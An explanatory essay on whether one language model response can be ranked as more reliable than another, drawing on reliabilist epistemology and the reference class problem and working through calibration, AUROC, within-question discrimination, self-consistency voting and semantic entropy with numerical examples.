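# Whether one language model response can be ranked as more reliable than another, and what evidence would show it

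## What it means to call one response more reliable than another

A large language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and writes a continuation, the response. Given the same prompt twice, it can return responses that reach different answers. Someone who asks how many prime numbers lie between 100 and 150 may get ten, which is right, or nine. A person who doesn't know the answer then has to decide which response to trust. Researchers study this choice under names such as confidence estimation, uncertainty quantification and verification, and their methods can all be used to rank responses by reliability. The meaning of such a ranking is less obvious than it looks, because "reliable" usually describes something that performs many times, such as a witness or a thermometer, and a response happens only once.

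### How one prompt yields different responses

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling procedure picks one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Each token's probability therefore depends on the prompt and on every token already written (*Confidence over Time*, 2026). The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities.

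The temperature, T, controls how random the choice of token is. Each token has a weight of exp(score / T), and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If three candidate tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The leading token's probability rises to about 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 51% at 2. By convention, a temperature of zero means always choosing the token with the highest score.

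One unlikely token can change the answer, because every later token depends on it. If the model opens with "There are nine", the rest of the response will probably be consistent with that number. If it opens by listing 101, 103 and 107, it can get the count from the list. Even at temperature zero, a hosted model does not always give the same response to the same prompt, because rounding in the hardware's arithmetic can vary with whatever else the server is processing. That variation sometimes changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

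While the model computes its scores, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called hidden states, which researchers can record and analyse. A confidence score is any number attached to a response that is meant to rise with its chance of being correct. According to *Confidence over Time*, a common baseline is the probability of the response itself.

### Three readings of the claim

"A is more reliable than B" can mean at least the following:

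1. The outcome reading: A's answer is correct and B's is not.
2. The evidence reading: on the available evidence, A is more likely to be correct than B.
3. The process reading: A came from a process with a higher success rate than the process behind B.

On the outcome reading, a response is more reliable than another if it is correct and the other is not, so checking the answers settles the ranking. The primes example can be checked by hand against the list 101, 103, 107, 109, 113, 127, 131, 137, 139, 149. Two responses that give the same answer tie, as do two different wrong ones. Long responses that are partly right need a finer grade than correct or incorrect. On this reading, "more reliable" means only "correct", and once the answers have been checked, there is mostly no need for a ranking. The reading is mainly useful in experiments, where researchers label each response 1 or 0 and then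 test whether some score would have predicted the labels.

Most people choosing between two responses probably have the evidence reading in mind. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines confidence as the probability that a particular response to a particular query is correct. This probability depends on what the person judging knows, so a mathematician and a novice can rank A and B in opposite orders without either of them reasoning badly. The outcome of one pair doesn't refute a ranking, since a response with a 70% chance of being correct still has a 30% chance of being wrong. The relevant test is how often the favoured responses were correct across many other cases in which people had this kind of evidence.

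*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the evidence reading stricter. The paper groups responses with the same meaning into one answer class and assumes that exactly one class is correct. Credences (degrees of belief) over the classes must then sum to one, so more confidence in "ten" leaves less for "nine", and two responses that both conclude "ten" get the same credence even if their arguments differ. The paper distinguishes this credence from how often the model produces each answer, because raising the temperature changes how often the model writes "nine" but does not change the evidence about prime numbers. The paper uses the credence as a standard for judging scores and does not assume that the model's internal state contains one.

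The process reading has a long history in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, and he defined reliability roughly as a tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. In his example, a man thinks he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far away, because beliefs formed from distant glimpses are wrong more often. The parallel with language models requires only outputs that can be true or false and a way to count how many are true, so it holds whether or not a model has beliefs.

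Under the process reading, we also measure reliability by counting. We run the process many times on questions with known answers and record the success rate. Goldman declined to say whether "tendency" meant the actual long-run frequency or what would happen in hypothetical runs. The choice matters less for a language model than for Jones, who will not see that goat again, because anyone with access to the model can submit the same prompt a thousand times. But a success rate doesn't establish whether a single output is correct. Goldman accepted that reliable processes sometimes produce false beliefs, so some justified beliefs are false. Similarly, B may be correct and A wrong even though A came from the more reliable process.

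### Why two samples from one model tie

Suppose A and B are two samples from the same model, with the same prompt and settings. If a response's reliability is the success rate of the process that produced it, then A and B are equally reliable, because the same process produced both.

Let p be the chance that a sampled response to this prompt is correct, and let A and B be drawn independently. The chance that A is right and B wrong is p(1 − p), the same as the chance that B is right and A wrong. If the model gets the primes question right 90% of the time, that is a good reason to trust either response but no reason to prefer A, because each of these mixed results occurs in 9% of pairs. Someone who learns that exactly one of the two responses is right still has only an even chance of picking it.

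Breaking the tie requires an observable feature that A has and B lacks, and responses with the feature must be correct at a different rate from responses without it. Suppose half the samples list the primes before counting them, and 80% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the rest, for an overall rate of 60%. If A contains a list and B does not, there is a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) that A is right and B is wrong, and an 8% chance (0.2 × 0.4) of the reverse. When exactly one of the two is correct, it is A about 86% of the time (48/56).

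A feature can rank response A above response B only if it differs between them and is associated with correctness. The order in which the samples arrived differs between A and B, but first samples are no more likely to be correct than second ones. The difficulty of the question strongly affects whether a response is correct, but it is the same for A and B. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* uses the model's past performance on similar queries as one of its inputs. This can improve an estimate of whether a given response is correct, but it is the same for every response to one query, so it can't rank them on its own. Features that can differ between responses include the length or format of the text, the token probabilities, the hidden states, agreement with further samples, and the result of an outside check. Whether any of these is associated with correctness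 is an empirical question.

The evidence reading does not avoid this problem. A's list is evidence for A only if responses with lists are right more often, or if the reader can check the list, in which case the evidence comes from the check. This holds even though someone who reads both responses has different evidence about each and may find A's list persuasive.

### Other models and other prompts

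Ranking two responses is easier when different models wrote them, because knowing which model wrote each one can be enough to rank them before anyone reads them. If one model answers 80% of such questions correctly and another 60%, and their errors are independent, only the stronger model is right in 32% of cases and only the weaker model is right in 12%. Models may well make the same mistakes, which would shrink both figures, but the difference between them would still be 20 points.

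Whether one response counts as more reliable than another can depend on the range of questions considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, the record of a process across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, its success in situations close to the one at hand. A model with the better overall record may be worse at counting primes.

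Two responses to different prompts can both be correct, and the difficulty of the questions is a good basis for ranking them. An editor with a hundred answers and time to verify ten would benefit greatly from a score that measures only question difficulty. The same score would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question, such as "ten" and "nine". A high AUROC (the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one) over a mixed set of questions therefore does not show that a score can order two answers to one of them.

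### Which class a response belongs to

A ranking by features sorts responses into classes and compares their success rates. But any response has many features, so it belongs to many classes. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the usual statement of the problem, which Hans Reichenbach gave in 1949. He wrote that to find the probability of a single event, one must first place it in a class, but the event fits into many classes with different probabilities.

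Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them pay. Ten of those attending are Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if one treats him as an attendee, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. The obvious class to consult is Canadian scouts, but Alfred is the only one. (Taken strictly, the figures give him away: nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, so with ten payers someone counts twice, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven payers the deduction fails and the puzzle stands.)

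Following the philosopher Alan Hájek, Roth and Tolbert say that the reference class problem arises when a case falls into two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the classes have different rates. This often happens with responses. Suppose a model's responses are correct more often when they include a list and also more often when they are short. Response A is long and has a list, while response B is short and has none. A ranks higher if responses are classed by format, but B ranks higher if they are classed by length. The choice of class can therefore change the order of two responses as well as the rate assigned to each. One remedy is to compare long responses that have lists with short responses that don't, but each added feature leaves fewer graded examples to count.

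*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the reference class problem remains even when probabilities are treated as credences, or degrees of belief, which can be defined without a class. On that paper's account, the hard part of judging an individual case is knowing which objective considerations should constrain the credence, whichever interpretation of probability one prefers. For example, a person who is 80% confident in response A because 80% of responses with lists are correct has already chosen responses with lists as the reference class.

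### The same problem in epistemology

Goldman saw that his own theory had this difficulty. Only a type of process has a success rate, and the type can be described broadly or narrowly. A type described so narrowly that it has only one instance has a success rate of 100% if that one belief was true and zero if it was not. This extreme case is easy to construct with a language model. A process with a fixed model, prompt, settings and random seed can produce only one response, apart from rounding differences. Its success rate is 100% if that response is correct and zero otherwise, so the process reading becomes the same as the outcome reading.

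Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, made this the central objection to theories like Goldman's. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is one near the house. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so reliability does not obviously apply to it. The types it belongs to do have success rates, but these vary widely. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and judging that a maple is near from a characteristically maple-like view is much more reliable. Because Smith is looking through a window pane, she is also identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally very unreliable.

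Conee and Feldman require any solution to select the relevant type by a principle and to give defensible verdicts, without relying on a prior judgement about how good the evidence is. They compare a theory that lacks such a principle to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, made by someone who decides which type is suitable after seeing which horse won. A ranking method is open to the same objection if its designer chooses the features after seeing which responses were correct and then cites those same responses as proof that the method works.

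One reply, from Mark Heller, is that context picks out the type, as it does for many ordinary words: people call things reliable every day and understand each other. Conee and Feldman grant that this sometimes works. If Jones says that he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key, and then calls the way he just started it reliable, everyone knows which type he means. But they deny that ordinary talk about knowledge picks out a type in this way, because someone can say that Smith knows there is a maple outside without having any process in mind. They seem right about Smith. Someone who ranks responses by a stated rule, however, has named the types in advance, and so is much closer to Jones. Heller's reply may therefore be more useful for ranking responses than for the theory of knowledge. It explains what a claim of reliability refers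 to once a rule has been stated, though it gives no reason to adopt one rule over another.

James Beebe's reply tries to supply that reason. Kampa explains in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that Beebe first requires all members of a type to solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure on the same kind of cognitive system. Among the types that meet this requirement, the relevant one is the broadest class that no further feature divides into groups with different rates of truth. Its definition leaves out the day of the week, because inferences made on a Wednesday are as good as any others, but includes favourable viewing conditions, which do affect the rate of truth. A statistician would give similar advice for responses, which is to keep splitting them into smaller groups until doing so no longer changes the success rate.

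Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson found a flaw in Beebe's rule. Any class can be divided into its true members and its false ones. Each half is perfectly uniform, so the rule always ends with that division and, in their phrase, "reliability collapses into truth". Kampa accepts the objection and proposes a repair. For ranking responses, a more practical repair is to use only features that someone can observe without knowing the answer and that recur often enough to count. This restriction prevents the collapse, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim to have found the one correct class.

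Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, doubts that anyone can avoid the problem. In his first example, a doctor named Sandra uses a simple decision tree to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk, because she knows that the tree does better than doctors do. Her conclusion looks justified on any theory, but the justification appeals to the tree's record, and her judgement also belongs to countless other types with worse records. To show that deciding on a type in advance is not enough, Bishop adds Paula, who spends an afternoon on a few thousand correct sums and then five minutes on absurdly hopeful beliefs about her future. She defends those beliefs by saying that nearly everything she came to believe between noon and five was true. Someone reasons the same way if they trust a model's doubtful legal citation because its other answers that day,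 mostly about spelling, were right. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes Bishop's wider conclusion and ties the problem to process reliabilism in particular, along with two other sorts of problem that he regards as essentially the same. Rankings based on success rates have the problem on either view, so the dispute matters little for them.

Roth and Tolbert give the most useful reply for someone who has to rank responses, though it applies to rules that score many cases. Two scoring rules can both match the observed success rates in every class anyone has checked, yet often differ by more than some margin, say five percentage points. The cases on which they differ by that much fall into two groups, those where the first rule gives the higher probability and those where the second does. At least one group must be reasonably large. Within it, the rules' average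 predictions differ by more than five points, so at least one rule must miss the actual success rate by more than two and a half points. Grading examples from the group shows which rule is wrong, and correcting that rule lowers its average squared error. Because the error cannot fall below zero, the process must eventually stop, at which point the rules nearly agree on nearly all cases. For a modest starting error and a five-point margin, Roth and Tolbert give around 800 rounds and up to 34,000 examples as a guide to scale.

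*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* goes further and denies that the reference class problem is a real problem. If every probability is a model's prediction, as its title suggests, then two models can give different numbers for the same case without paradox. Roth and Tolbert, more cautiously, hold that no amount of data removes the problem for an individual case. Applied to language models, their result means that enough graded responses can expose and correct large, frequent disagreements between two scoring rules, but the corrected rules may still rank responses A and B in opposite orders.

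## Choosing a measure that compares answers to the same question

When two scoring rules rank responses A and B in opposite orders, a researcher can compare how the rules did on other responses that someone has already graded. The result depends on the measure, and three common ones are expected calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC. A rule can do very well on all three without ever distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, because recognising easy questions improves its results on each of them.

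### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct responses, so that about 80% of the responses scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value. Calibration only makes sense for scores on a probability scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids calibration measures because the confidence a model states is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

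Ten graded responses are enough to show how the measures work. Five have a score of 0.8, and four of these are correct. The other five have a score of 0.4, and one of these is correct.

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the responses into bins by score, finds the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (responses in bin ÷ all responses) × |share correct − mean score|

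*SCOPE* (2026), for instance, uses ten bins of equal width. In the example, responses scored 0.8 were correct 80% of the time, a gap of zero, and responses scored 0.4 were correct 20% of the time, a gap of 0.2. These two bins each hold half the responses, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one:

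Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

For the ten responses, this is (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 1 × 0.6² + 4 × 0.4²) ÷ 10 = 0.18. Lower is better for both measures. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the one wrong response with a score of 0.8 contributes 0.64 of the total of 1.8.

### Discrimination

AUROC ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. It uses every pair that consists of one correct and one incorrect response, called a mixed pair here. The score wins a pair if the correct response has the higher value:

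AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ mixed pairs

The example has five correct and five incorrect responses, which make 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The correct response has the higher score in 16 pairs (0.8 against 0.4), the same score in 8 and the lower score in 1. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.8.

Two other scores for the same ten responses show how much a score's calibration can differ from its discrimination. One gives every response 0.5, and the other gives each correct response 0.9 and each incorrect one 0.8.

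| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.4, as above | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 for every response | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 if correct, 0.8 if incorrect | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, because half the responses are correct, but it can't rank them. The last score ranks them perfectly but is far too confident about the incorrect ones. The constant score still gets the better Brier score, which is a good reason not to rely on the Brier score for choosing between responses.

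Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that good calibration does not imply good discrimination, or the reverse. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models on medical questions, gives an example. Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. Its probabilities were far too high, but they still tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

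For someone choosing between two responses, poor calibration is a less serious fault than failing to rank them, because it is easier to fix. Relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0 makes the last score in the table perfect on every measure, and AUROC doesn't change under any relabelling that keeps the order. Relabelling can't make a constant score of 0.5 rank the responses. Calibration matters more when deciding whether to act on the preferred response at all.

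### Two scores that recognise only the question

AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, but the two answers can be to different questions. Two constructed cases show why that is a problem.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A confidence score gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. This score is perfectly calibrated, and if there are as many easy questions as hard ones, its Brier score is 0.0475 and its AUROC over all the responses is 0.95, both excellent results. But two answers to the same question always get the same score, so it can't help choose between them.

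The case from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, is small enough to count by hand. There are two questions with ten responses each. Nine responses to question X are correct, and all ten have a score of 1. One response to question Y is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. Together there are ten correct and ten incorrect responses, which make 100 mixed pairs:

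- In 81 pairs, a correct response to X beats an incorrect response to Y.
- In 18 pairs, both responses answer the same question and tie.
- In one pair, the correct response to Y loses to the incorrect response to X.

The pooled AUROC, computed over all twenty responses, is (81 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.9. For each question separately, it is 0.5, the same as chance.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, states that any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly one half, because it ties every pair of responses to the same question. An AUROC above one half must therefore come from some difference between the responses. Researchers can use this measure to test whether a feature breaks the tie between two samples from one model.

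### Counting only pairs from the same question

The remedy is to keep the AUROC formula and discard every pair that crosses questions. The result is within-question discrimination, or W:

W = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ mixed pairs, with both responses in each pair answering the same question

A question with r correct and s incorrect responses supplies r × s pairs. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong supply none, so they drop out. In Zhou and colleagues' study, only 865 of the 1,290 combinations of a model and a question had both correct and incorrect responses.

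Ties need half credit because someone who has to choose between two tied responses can only guess. Leaving tied pairs out makes a coarse score look better than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model score competing responses to 5,000 prompts. The model tied about two thirds of all pairs. It agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of the remaining pairs, but on only 55.2% of all pairs when ties counted as half.

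Giving ties no credit is also a mistake, because a constant score would then get 0 instead of 0.5. The formula Taubenfeld and colleagues print gives ties no credit, but they probably gave ties some credit when they computed their results. They report 52.2% for a confidence rating that can only be 0 or 1. Such a rating ties on many pairs, and this one was also the least useful score they tried, so it is very unlikely to have ranked more than half of the pairs correctly without credit for ties.

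Researchers also have to decide how to combine results across questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues weight by pair, pooling the mixed pairs from all questions to compute one fraction. Zhou and colleagues weight by question, computing a value for each question and taking the plain average. Suppose a model answers two questions 30 times each. It gets the first right 15 times, which gives 225 mixed pairs, and W is 0.6. It gets the second right 29 times, which gives 29 mixed pairs, and W is 0.9. Weighting by question gives 0.75, while weighting by pair gives (225 × 0.6 + 29 × 0.9) ÷ 254, or about 0.63.

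Weighting by pair gives the chance of correctly ordering a randomly chosen mixed pair, and it gives the most weight to questions the model gets right about half the time. That suits someone who plans to draw two responses and keep one, because two new responses to those questions are also the most likely to differ in correctness. Weighting by question describes performance on the average question, but in the example a single wrong response then counts as much as 15 wrong responses to the other question. The choice can matter when the signal is weak. For one score, Bulut got 0.515 when weighting by pair and 0.496 when weighting questions by their number of failures, though neither value differed detectably from chance.

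W can't be computed when there is only one response per question. A partial substitute is to compare only responses to questions of equal difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups attempts by the difficulty of their questions, computes AUROC within each group and weights the groups by their number of mixed pairs. This removes the credit for recognising easy questions, to the extent that the difficulty estimates are accurate. But the pairs still come from different questions, so a score could order them well by some other property of the question, such as its topic.

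### How pooling hides the same-question pairs

A pooled AUROC does include the same-question pairs. Both Bulut and Zhou and colleagues separate them out:

pooled AUROC = λ × same-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × different-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of mixed pairs in which both responses answer the same question, and the same-question AUROC is W weighted by pair. For questions X and Y, λ is 18%. The score ranks 81 of the 82 different-question pairs correctly, or 98.8%. The formula then gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.9, as before.

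With more questions, λ becomes very small. Suppose it is 1% and the different-question AUROC is 0.8. If the score orders same-question pairs no better than chance, the pooled AUROC is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.797. If it orders them all correctly, the pooled AUROC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.802. The difference is half a percentage point, which most papers would round away or attribute to noise.

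A same-question share, λ, of 1% is realistic. If all questions have the same number of responses and are equally hard, a correct response is as likely to be paired with an incorrect response to one question as to any other, so λ is one divided by the number of questions. Unequal difficulty lowers λ because correct responses are then concentrated on the easy questions and incorrect ones on the hard questions. A benchmark of 100 questions with equal numbers of responses therefore has a λ of at most 1%, however many responses each question has. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, different-question pairs made up 99.05% of mixed pairs on average. One of their scores had a same-question value of 0.583, a different-question value of 0.801 and a pooled value of 0.799. Bulut points out that with a single response per question, λ is zero and the pooled value includes no same-question comparisons.

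Bulut gives an example of a score that misranks every same-question pair of a successful and a failed attempt. It rates each attempt at a mathematics problem by the success rate of the *other* attempts at that problem. Suppose two of four attempts succeed. A successful attempt has one success among the other three, while a failed attempt has two, so the failed attempt gets the higher score. The same happens for any problem with mixed results, so W is exactly zero. Yet on 192,315 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1, this score, which doesn't use the text of the solutions, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873.

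Pooling can also put two scores in the wrong order. Suppose λ is 1%, and one score has a same-question AUROC of 0.7 and a different-question AUROC of 0.75, while a second has 0.5 and 0.8. The pooled values are about 0.75 and 0.80, so the second score ranks higher even though it is no better than chance at comparing answers to the same question. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals when researchers pool parts of a benchmark that differ in difficulty. It relates them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are merged.

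The gap isn't always this wide. For a verifier that scores attempted software fixes, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports an AUROC of 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks. A high pooled AUROC can occur with either a high W or a useless one, and only calculating W separately shows which.

### Why voting accuracy does not test a ranking

Researchers often evaluate a confidence score by using it in a vote. They sample several responses to a question, add up the scores of those that give the same answer, and return the answer with the largest total. High accuracy in this vote does not by itself show that the score ranks responses well.

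In a counterexample from Zhou and colleagues, four of five responses give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the fifth is correct and scores 2. The ranking is perfect (W = 1) because the correct response scores higher than every incorrect one, but the wrong answer wins the score-weighted vote by 4 to 2. If the correct response swaps scores with one of the wrong ones, W falls to 0.375, and the wrong answer still wins, now by 5 to 1.

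The error can also go in the other direction. If four correct responses each score 1 and one wrong response scores 2, the vote returns the right answer even though the score ranks the wrong response above every correct one. In all these cases, the number of votes decides the outcome because the scores are too similar to overturn it.

A fairer test compares a weighted vote with an unweighted vote on the same responses. Taubenfeld and colleagues did this for four confidence scores and found that those with higher W also saved more samples. ECE was a poor guide to which scores helped. After the researchers rescaled the scores to improve their calibration, the rating of 0 or 1 had the lowest ECE of the four, but it also had the lowest W and helped the vote least. These results support W, but they cover only four scores, and the gain from weighting also depends on how the weights are scaled, so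 W and voting gains are not interchangeable.

### What a value of W buys

A value such as 0.62 is easier to interpret if we work out how much the scores help someone who draws two responses and keeps the higher-scoring one, tossing a coin if they tie.

Let p be the chance that one response to the prompt is correct, and let the two responses be independent. Both are correct with probability p², and then the choice doesn't matter. Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), and the score picks it with probability W. If both are wrong, no score can help. The accuracy of the chosen response is therefore

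p² + 2p(1 − p)W

Keeping a response at random has an accuracy of p. Subtracting p leaves the gain:

gain = 2p(1 − p)(W − 0.5)

With p = 0.4 and W = 0.62, the gain is 0.48 × 0.12 = 0.0576, so accuracy rises from 40% to 45.8%. A perfect score would raise it to 64%, since 36% of pairs contain no correct response. A W of 0.62 therefore achieves 24% of the possible improvement. Landesberg calls this share the recovery rate, and it equals 2W − 1 when each of the two responses is either right or wrong. A score with W below 0.5 makes the choice worse than random.

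The same W raises accuracy more on some prompts than on others. A W of 0.62 adds 6 percentage points when p is 0.5, about 2 when p is 0.9 and about 1 when p is 0.05, because two responses rarely differ in correctness when the question is very easy or very hard. Two sets of prompts can therefore have the same average accuracy and very different gains. Average accuracy is 50% both when every prompt has a p of 0.5 and when half have a p of 0.95 and half 0.05, but this W adds 6 points in the first set and only 1.1 in the second. The gain over a whole set is the average of 2p(1 − p) across the prompts, multiplied by W − 0.5, with W weighted by pair.

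In the earlier primes example, the response with a list was the correct one 86% of the time, but only among pairs where only one response had a list. Often both responses have lists or neither does, and the feature can't distinguish them. Counting those pairs as ties lowers W to about 0.71. By the formula, preferring the response with a list then raises accuracy from 60% to 70%.

With more than two responses, W alone does not predict the gain. Iyengar derives a formula for the accuracy of keeping the top-scored response from any number of candidates, which reduces to the one above when there are two. As the number grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct responses among those with the highest score. For example, take a p of 0.4 and two scores that can only be high or low. The first is high for 24% of correct responses and no incorrect ones. The second is low for 24% of incorrect responses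 and high for all other responses. Both have a W of 0.62, and both raise accuracy to 45.8% with two candidates. With very many candidates, accuracy approaches 100% under the first score, because at least one correct response will almost certainly score high and no incorrect one can. Under the second, it never exceeds 46.7%, because most incorrect responses share the top score with the correct ones.

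## Sampling the same prompt many times

When two responses to a prompt give different answers, you can usually sample ten or a hundred more and rank the two by which answer the model gives more often. Counting answers requires no access to the model's probabilities or hidden states, so it works with any model that can be given the same prompt repeatedly. But the count measures only how often the model gives an answer, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

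### Drawing, grouping and counting

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, with a temperature above zero.
2. Draw n responses independently, so that the model never sees one while writing another.
3. Group the responses that give the same answer.
4. Divide the size of each group by n to get its share.

The settings have to stay fixed because the shares depend on them. Suppose a single token decides between "ten" and "nine" in the primes example, and the model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. The share of "ten" rises to 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 60% at 2.

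*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered a multiple-choice question with "D" and gave almost all the probability to each token it wrote. Five samples then came out as D, A, B, D and C, and the correct answer was B. Sampling from the original probabilities would have produced D nearly every time, so the five samples were probably drawn at a higher temperature or with some other setting changed.

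Grouping is easy when the answer is a number or a letter, because a program can extract it and treat 26 and 26.00 as the same, as in *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026). For free text, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" implies nothing on its own, but as answers to a question about France's capital, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other. A much smaller language model judges each pair. Compared with hand labels on 300 responses, its judgements were 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

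Mistakes in grouping can create disagreement where there is none. In an example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), one sample dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and two dated it to 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and flagged the answer as doubtful. Some answers are neither the same nor completely different, such as "Olympia" and "Greece" in response to a question about the city of Zeus, an example from *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023). That paper therefore also tries scores that use degrees of similarity instead of groups.

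### Self-consistency

The simplest use of the groups is to return the answer from the largest one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) called this self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then drew 40 responses to each question and took a majority vote on the final answers alone.

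Wang and colleagues asked a model how far apart Henry's two stops were on a 60-mile bike trip, if he stopped after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. At temperature zero, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang's team hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more than mistaken ones do. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, voting among sampled answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% at temperature zero to 74.4%.

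A majority vote amplifies whichever answer the model writes most often. Suppose the model gives only two answers and writes the correct one 60% of the time. A majority of nine samples is then correct 73% of the time, and a majority of 65 samples is correct 95% of the time. If the model writes the correct answer only 40% of the time, adding samples makes the vote less accurate, from 27% with nine samples to 5% with 65.

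*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) defines "backfire" as a 64-sample vote having lower expected accuracy than a single response. With small models, voting backfired on most of the hard science problems in the study. Agreement among a few samples did not identify the problems on which voting would help, so it was not a useful test for deciding when to vote.

Voting also helps less with stronger models. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that accuracy on newer models levelled off after a few samples and sometimes fell with many. The paper recommends keeping the method for difficult problems, which seems to conflict with the evidence that voting can backfire on hard ones. Both findings make sense if voting helps mainly on questions of middling difficulty, where the model often makes mistakes but still gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. Nobody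 can tell from the votes alone whether a new question falls in that range.

Majority voting nevertheless remains a standard baseline. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) proposes counting separately how often another method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one (a rescue) and a correct majority answer with a wrong one (a regression). The change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two counts.

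### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how spread out the groups are. If p₁, p₂ and so on are their shares, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm, ln, is in units called nats. It is zero if all n responses give the same answer and ln n, its maximum, if they all give different answers.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure because the entropy of exact wordings can be misleading. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 when "Paris" and "It's Paris" are grouped as one answer with probability 0.9. Their version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the responses in each group. Farquhar and colleagues added a version that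 counts the responses in each group instead, for use when the model's probabilities aren't available, and found that it worked about as well.

To test the measure, Farquhar and colleagues drew ten responses per question at a temperature of 1 and one more at 0.1, which served as the model's answer. They graded that answer and checked whether low entropy among the first ten predicted that it was correct. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of exact wordings. The models had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

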